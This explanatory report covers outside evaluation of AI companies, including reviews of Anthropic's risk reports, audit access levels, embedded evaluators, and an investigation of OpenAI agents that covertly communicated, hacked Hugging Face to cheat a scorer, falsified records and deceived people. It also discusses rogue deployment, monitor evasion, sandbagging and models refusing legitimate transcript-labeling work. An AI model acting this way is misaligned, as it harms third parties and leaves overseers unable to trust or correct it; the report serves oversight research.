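Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI assistance had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News outlets repeated this, including Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

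METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than two" is accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. The public wording also omitted how unsure Anthropic was about whether the acceleration was above or below two, and only a reader with both versions could have noticed the omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5, as part of a larger study of research speed at the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of July 15, the last day the risk report covered, was low. But it thought that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. That judgment expressed uncertainty, and Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward the view that the company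 had not crossed the threshold in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that, from her reading of the larger study and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed it.

On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The announcement therefore doesn't settle whether the company had already met the threshold in July, and nothing in the public record shows whether METR's review influenced the announcement. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

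### What a reviewer can and cannot catch

These reviews are good at catching bad reasoning. Without running any experiments, METR could see that sixteen answers of "under 50%" don't establish that the risk is very low, that research can accelerate before anyone fully automates it, and that a missing answer doesn't count as a no. By comparing the private and public texts, it could also see where Anthropic had simplified.

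Reviewers have much more trouble checking the facts a risk report relies on. In the pilot, Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and METR could not verify them. A company could mislead a reviewer by leaving out an inconvenient test, or by answering a checklist question falsely and hoping that nobody on its staff objected. METR found no sign that Anthropic had done this, but the method would do little to protect a reviewer from a company that did.

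Honest companies can also be wrong about themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors' work from May 2025 to April 2026. This affected 133 million chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the staff who wrote the February report didn't know about this gap, they couldn't have told a reviewer about it. METR had not reviewed the sections on biological weapons anyway, because a reviewer examines only the parts of the report it has agreed to cover.

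A second case is closer to automated research. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Reviewers can sometimes uncover such a mistake with a well-chosen question, as METR did when it asked about the chain of thought, but they have to think of the question and someone at the company has to investigate.

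### Why the method is still worth using

A review takes less work than the alternatives. It requires a small team, a set of documents and some hours of the company's time, but no new tests or outside connections to the company's systems. The pilot took about ten weeks from first draft to publication. For the review published in May, METR finished its final versions less than eight weeks after Anthropic sent the supporting material.

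Reviewers can also repeat the review for every report. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a sabotage report on Opus 4.6. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as "relatively lightweight". Repeated reviews let objections accumulate. METR complained in the spring that Anthropic had overlooked acceleration short of full automation, and by November the pace of acceleration was the central question.

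Even a review that is quick by these standards can lag behind model development. By the time METR finished the review it published in May, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor the review covered. The November review was published sixteen weeks after the date for which it assessed the risks.

The company also has a lot of control over whether a review happens and whether it is published. Some laws now require reports on internal use, but METR carried out these reviews by agreement with Anthropic. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, can request an outside review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the reviews that came out in May and October 2026, but did not. By November, its stated right was only to redact non-public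 information, and METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on what was removed.

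## Supervised access to unreleased models and internal records

A reviewer of a risk report relies mostly on what the company has written. Under supervised access, an evaluator can also test the model or read records of its work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test it through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It gave the model five kinds of task, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Such tests mainly help answer the first question, since the second requires information from inside the company.

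### What each kind of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by how deeply evaluators can look into a model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. With black-box access, the shallowest kind, an evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. If the model completes a research task, it clearly has that ability. A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, a safety filter may have stopped it, the evaluator may have prompted it badly, or the model may have done poorly on purpose. A company can rule out the filter by turning it off, and can also supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

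Rare behavior is also hard to detect. If a model does something once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A model that underperforms on purpose may say so in its raw chain of thought. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence of full effort, so METR asks companies whether training has shaped the reasoning. Charnock and colleagues list the chain of thought under black-box access, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as gray-box, so a reader who sees either label should check what the evaluator received.

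Gray-box access gives a partial view of the model's internal workings. An evaluator might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word, and could multiply the probabilities of the words in an answer to get the probability of the whole answer. That would reveal an answer that the model gives once in 10,000 runs without 30,000 runs of testing, but only if the evaluator had thought of that exact wording. Some evaluators with gray-box access can also train the model further on their own examples. If a little training brings out an ability that no prompt did, the earlier tests had underestimated the model.

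With white-box access, an evaluator can examine everything that happens inside the network and look for signs of deception there, even when the model's text looks innocent. Such access allows the most accurate tests, but it could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. To reduce that risk, a company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators work through a restricted interface or on its premises.

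To learn how a model came to behave as it does, an evaluator would compare checkpoints to find out when a behavior appeared and search the training data for whatever encouraged it. Even complete access to the finished model doesn't show this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to search training data for similar behavior. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the data to see how the resulting model changes.

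Internal records matter most for research automation, because testing a model doesn't show how the company uses it. These records include logs of agents' work, computing accounts, incident reports and notes of decisions. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or even basic documentation of how a company had trained its model. The deepest access they knew of consisted of API testing, some chains of thought, model versions with fewer safeguards, a few documents, written assurances from the company and one staff interview.

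Evaluators also need time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. METR had half that for Opus 5.5, and outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have time only to run the tests they already have, not to design new ones or repeat those that failed. Companies can reasonably object that longer tests can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. This objection is much weaker for a model that staff already use internally, since there may be no release to delay.

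### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can catch | What they can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Requests to several versions of one system, chains of thought and some documents, for a few weeks or months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
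| 2: moderate | A partial view of the models' internals, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews, for months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Full access to all models, training data and decisions, over several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
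| 4: very high | Constant verification, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

At the lowest level, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the highest, the auditor could confirm whether a company had kept to an agreed restriction, even if the company tried to cheat. An arms control treaty requires that kind of confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for all developers of advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of 2026, and levels 3 and 4 possibly during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of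 the group work for organizations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal.

For research automation, the biggest difference is between levels 2 and 3. An auditor at level 2 could examine every system the company disclosed and still not know about an undisclosed research model. Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, "portfolio blindness," in which auditors approve a company's best-known product and overlook a riskier system elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove its agents' attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public models would not have covered that prototype.

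### The narrower role that companies prefer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a narrower role for outsiders. They can confirm a company's safety tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods and reasoning. They can also check the company's claims with their own methods, or contribute expertise and staff that the company lacks. The Forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work but don't replace it, and its report doesn't cover broader auditing. Companies decide when to involve outsiders and how deep the assessment goes.

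This approach is practical because company staff know their systems better than any visitor, and some experiments are too large for outsiders to repeat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example. Before releasing a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to see how much harm a malicious user could do. Few outside organizations have the equipment for this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead, and changed the experiment in response.

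The Forum's evaluators examine claims about the safety of particular models, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing power and how it makes decisions. This broader scope is closer to what outsiders need to judge research automation.

### Four companies in one risk report

METR tried a version of the broader role in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was. METR assessed the companies over a set period, from February 16 to March 16, so it didn't have to wait for any of them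 to announce a release.

METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use publicly, and METR wrote a joint report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment on it but not veto it. However, any company could have left the project without public notice before approving its information, even after reading a damaging private report.

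The main question was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but its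 quality varied, and a METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks found weaknesses in it.

Access to non-public information strengthened one step of METR's argument. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can catch a complicated plot only if the model has to write the plot down. METR tested how well models performed without written reasoning, which any outsider with API access could have done. It also learned enough about how the companies had built their best models to conclude that none could carry out a long chain of reasoning without writing it out. METR said that this breadth and depth of access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects.

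But METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Such reliance is typical of a level 1 audit, though METR examined far more of each company than that level involves. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't especially relevant to its main conclusion, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful for judging the industry in early 2026 than for identifying which company monitored its agents worst. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

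### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Less than two months after METR published that report, OpenAI lost control of a large group of agents. It had started tens of thousands of them on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

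On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they tried to conceal what they did. The investigators were not to assess how the behavior had arisen in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned fixes would help. OpenAI also chose the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13. By OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and the compromise of the company's own systems continued after July 13. The investigators could therefore describe this attack in detail but could not say how unusual it was.

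The team worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR had argued just before the investigation that outsiders should be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behavior. Without the model, the team had to rely on what the agents had already done and written.

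Platformer noted that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report criticized OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and called for the kind of access and independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and bringing outsiders in early, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. Both judgments seem fair, because OpenAI supplied far more data than it had first offered but also decided which questions the data could answer.

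### How the investigators checked the records

OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. When the team asked for more, OpenAI provided another 200 or so transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the team couldn't tell how much was missing.

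The investigators discovered that the transcripts were incomplete by taking a random sample of messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 sampled messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. Its own larger check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators warned in their draft that they might be missing important events.

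OpenAI had earlier chosen to proceed with a limited set of transcripts because collecting everything would have taken substantial extra time. It now supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Some were already in the earlier set, and the two sets together contained about 1,300. When the investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more. They concluded they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

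Checking one set of records against another is probably the most useful technique in the investigation, and it could also help evaluators scrutinize automated research. An evaluator could pick random jobs from a company's computing records and ask to see the agent transcripts behind them. If the company couldn't produce many of the transcripts, the evaluator would know it was seeing only part of the agents' work. The method works only if the company can't easily edit the two sets of records to match.

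The agents can also make records unreliable. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified small parts of the record while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found no large-scale falsification but couldn't rule it out. An October post listed on METR's *Updates* page urges companies to treat the tools that record AI behavior as critical security infrastructure.

### When AI has to read the evidence

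Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 55 hours to read one million, so the team had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI allowed the agents 40 million tokens a minute at first, 180 million on the second visit, and 400 million on the third. It also turned off safety filters that had blocked some of the analysis.

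The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free credits in six days to study one incident. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire level 1 audit. A company whose agents do research all year would produce far more text. The company could also limit an investigation by keeping the token limit low, even if it withheld no documents.

The AI readers made ordinary mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader didn't say explicitly that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too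 concerning. Errors like this don't average out over many transcripts, because they all make the agents look better.

The AI readers might also have lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were using the model to examine copies of itself and other agents it had cooperated with. The investigators noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have. They could check only a small part of the work by hand, since the AI readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no team of people could have read the transcripts in the time available.

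Such work is easiest to check when someone knows the right answer. The transcripts didn't include the time of each action, so the team used AI to build a method for estimating it. They tested the method by having it predict known times that they had hidden. In about 139,000 tests, half the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, which confirmed that the method was usually accurate.

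Checking whether an agent was being deceptive is much harder, because it requires judgment. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested models on human-labeled transcripts from an earlier METR project. With false alarms allowed on 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on tests and about 80% of cases in which a model hid its abilities. Most of the hidden-ability cases were artificial, made by telling a model to do badly and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning, so real ones may be harder to spot.

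Even these good results would leave people with a lot of reading. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 transcripts contain a model hiding its abilities. The AI would find 80 of them and raise 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the transcripts it flagged would contain a real case, and it would miss 20 cases altogether. Hall and Thompson conclude that current AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not for catching nearly every instance. An estimate has to correct for the known errors:

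true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

If the AI flags 12.5% of transcripts, the true share is (12.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 10%. This formula works poorly for rare behavior. In the example with 100 cases, the AI would flag 5.075% of the transcripts. If the evaluator believed the false-alarm rate was 5.1% instead of 5%, the formula would give a share below zero.

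Evaluators can also add transcripts with known misbehavior to the records and count how many the AI finds. The Hugging Face team had real examples that served a similar purpose. Its first search for deception missed the falsified records. A later search specifically for them found at least 96 cases but still missed some that the team already knew about, so the team knew its count was too low.

A model from a different company could serve as a second reader, since it might not miss the same things as the first. Hall and Thompson are only beginning to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently. They found that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts when given METR's original prompt, so using the strongest models may require changing the prompt or getting the developer's help. A company is also unlikely to want its agents' raw reasoning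 sent to a competitor's servers. A freely downloadable model could instead run on the investigated company's own machines, with the evaluators choosing the model and writing its instructions.

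## Evaluators who work inside the company

The team that investigated the attack on Hugging Face had to ask OpenAI for every set of records, and it would not have discovered that most of the relevant transcripts were missing if it had not run its own check. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, has a better chance of finding out what records exist. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began to bring in such evaluators, but on very different terms.

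### The case for being on site

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) starts from the same attack. Tests of the finished model could not have caught the agents' behavior, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. An outsider who can only send requests to a model can't find out whether the company monitors every internal use of the model, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo Research was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

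METR ran into a similar limit in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made the main measurement unreliable. That measurement estimates the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

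METR still found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less. That could mean that OpenAI had fixed the problem, but it could also mean that the model had learned to evade the monitoring. The incidents OpenAI had shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR concluded that ordinary testing before release can't rule out that a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems.

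Suppose a company's monitors catch cheating in 5% of training attempts in March and 0.5% in June. An evaluator with access to the training records could check what the engineers changed in between. If they fixed the tasks so that cheating no longer earned a high score, the improvement is probably real. If they penalized the attempts that the monitors caught, training may have favored kinds of cheating that the monitors miss. Someone testing the model from outside might see equally good behavior in either case.

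Some problems also develop gradually. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI, which showed that models can increasingly favor their grader's preferences over users' instructions during reinforcement learning. Evaluators would need a series of checkpoints to see such a trend.

Conversations with staff may be as valuable as records. An engineer who built the system may mention a problem that a reviewer working from documents might not think to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

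Anthropic's argument is more about accountability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in a September essay that although the company's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) took this as an admission that a long report isn't necessarily complete. But Anthropic can't publish everything. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's solution is to show this material to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

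Having evaluators inside the company makes the public rely less on the company but more on the evaluator. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to be independent and to have expertise, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. To be independent, they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, added that tests should be repeatable, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Tests done on site are hard to repeat because a second group can't check the first one's work unless the company lets it in too.

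### From pledges to agreements

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow improvements in their models' capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. According to Ball, Amodei had changed his mind because AI systems were getting better at building the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and across the industry, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei also promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

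OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by pledging that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" at his company too. The phrase had no agreed meaning, which became important two months later. A METR researcher had already spent several weeks embedded at Anthropic earlier in the year.

On September 18, Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators would attack Anthropic's newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a combined total of at least $400 million a year. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most demanding kind of audit would cost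 several million dollars a year, so money is unlikely to limit this work.

OpenAI first published principles, in a September 22 document by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside safety experts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The safety case is central to the document. It is a structured argument that a company adequately manages the risks of some activity, and it includes the argument's assumptions and the risks that remain. OpenAI wanted assessors to examine whether the evidence for a safety case holds up, whether staff follow its conditions, and whether training rewards deception or cheating. Assessors would divide this work by expertise. Their access should let them "identify risks we may have missed", a goal against which to judge the terms OpenAI later offered.

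Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had started to give METR employee-like access. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The company encouraged its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories.

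Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners represent a government, while METR is there with Anthropic's consent. In October Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early discussions with several organizations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI followed on November 16, reaching agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

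### What each evaluator gets

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes common protocols for its four evaluators. The protocols cover the scope of the work, the secure on-site environment, disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The individual agreements still differ a great deal, and so do Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Task | Team and length | Models and records opened | Selection, payment and disputes |
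|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Attack the newest models, assess their alignment and test safeguards | Five-year plan | Newest models | Anthropic pays |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic supplies laptops and office space |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behavior | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power; common protocols cover disputes |
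| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; test its monitoring | Two assessments planned | Checkpoints, records of training and test attempts, and monitoring records from that run | Common protocols cover disputes |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training | Interpretability researchers | Models' internal workings | Common protocols cover disputes |
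| Transluce at OpenAI | Review internal tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents | OpenAI approves staff and covers computing but pays no fee; disputes can go to executives and a board committee |

The four assignments at OpenAI concern alignment and safeguards, which matter for automated research because a company relies on both when it lets agents do the work. None of the assignments is to find out how much AI has sped up the company's research, so even if all four evaluators reported good news, outsiders would still not know how much of the research OpenAI had automated. So far, only METR's work at Anthropic has addressed that question from inside a company.

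Apollo Research's assignment comes closest, which is to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo defines subversion as a model undermining the alignment or control of itself or its successors. A model that does a company's research would have many opportunities to do this, for example by altering its successor's training data.

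These claims depend on one another. When tests and internal monitoring find no subversion, that is good evidence only if the fourth claim is true and evaluators would have seen the reasoning behind any subversion. Because training can teach a model to hide such reasoning, Apollo needs to see training as well as tests and internal use. If it can examine only one stage of training, it can't rule out that another stage encouraged the behavior.

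METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover one training run. Within the agreed access, resources and safety arrangements, METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. A training run is a sensible place to look because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The second assessment would test the monitoring itself, following a similar exercise that METR and OpenAI had recently carried out.

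Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but an evaluator whose main job is to help the company is a weaker check on it. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator should disclose that it has discussed being bought by the company it evaluates.

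### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

Transluce has published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's staff before the pilot begins, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are legitimate, since the evaluators will see unreleased models. But OpenAI could also use its approval to keep out the evaluators most likely to find something embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had done so unless Transluce said whom OpenAI had rejected and why.

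Transluce can ask for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides on each request. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This reporting is probably Transluce's best protection, because any refusal will become public.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also approach that committee directly. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, so its most relevant findings on research automation might reach only the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, and these terms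 give Transluce no outside body to appeal to if it remains dissatisfied.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and temporary workspace. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. That last condition removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but an evaluator still has an incentive to stay on good terms with a client that might hire it again.

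Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, which raises the usual worry that a paid auditor needs the client's money. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, so a damaging finding could disrupt Accenture's own business. In October Anthropic said that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, and it is hard to see how Accenture fully meets that standard.

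Anthropic's defense is that no better source of money exists yet. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that funding should come from a common pool or from government. This defense has some merit, because an evaluation paid for by Anthropic may still be better than none, and a large customer also has good reasons to want the product to be safe. But the defense justifies only paying an evaluator, not choosing one that was already a major customer. Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that other evaluators were available.

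### Talking to employees at OpenAI

OpenAI's rules on conversations determine much of what its evaluators can learn and report. NPR and Mowshowitz describe Apollo's terms as follows.

1. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom the evaluators may talk to. The evaluators can ask to talk to others.
2. If an employee who is not on the list contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.
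3. The evaluators can't publish information based on a conversation unless they establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides an attestation, a formal statement confirming it.
4. If OpenAI declines to provide one, the evaluators can say so and explain how this limits their conclusions.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that monitoring was off for a week during a training run. If Apollo could check the monitoring records and found the gap, it could report the gap based on those records, subject to OpenAI's right to request redactions. If Apollo couldn't access the records, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI might confirm the engineer's account, explain that the engineer had confused two systems, or decline to attest. If it declined, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how much this weakened Apollo's conclusions, but they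 might not learn what the engineer had said.

The attestation rule has advantages. People misremember things and speak loosely, especially about systems somebody else built, so an evaluator who published every remark would publish some that were wrong, and staff would soon stop talking. An attestation also puts the company on record, much like the answers to METR's checklist of assumptions, and a false formal statement is riskier for a company than a false impression left by one employee.

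This rule is a problem when access is limited, because the fewer records an evaluator can open, the less it can establish independently and the more it needs OpenAI's confirmation. OpenAI decides both what the records cover and whether to confirm what staff say. Apollo's terms would make a refusal public, which should discourage OpenAI from refusing without good reason. But if Apollo reported a dozen refusals, readers couldn't easily tell whether they concerned serious problems or trade secrets.

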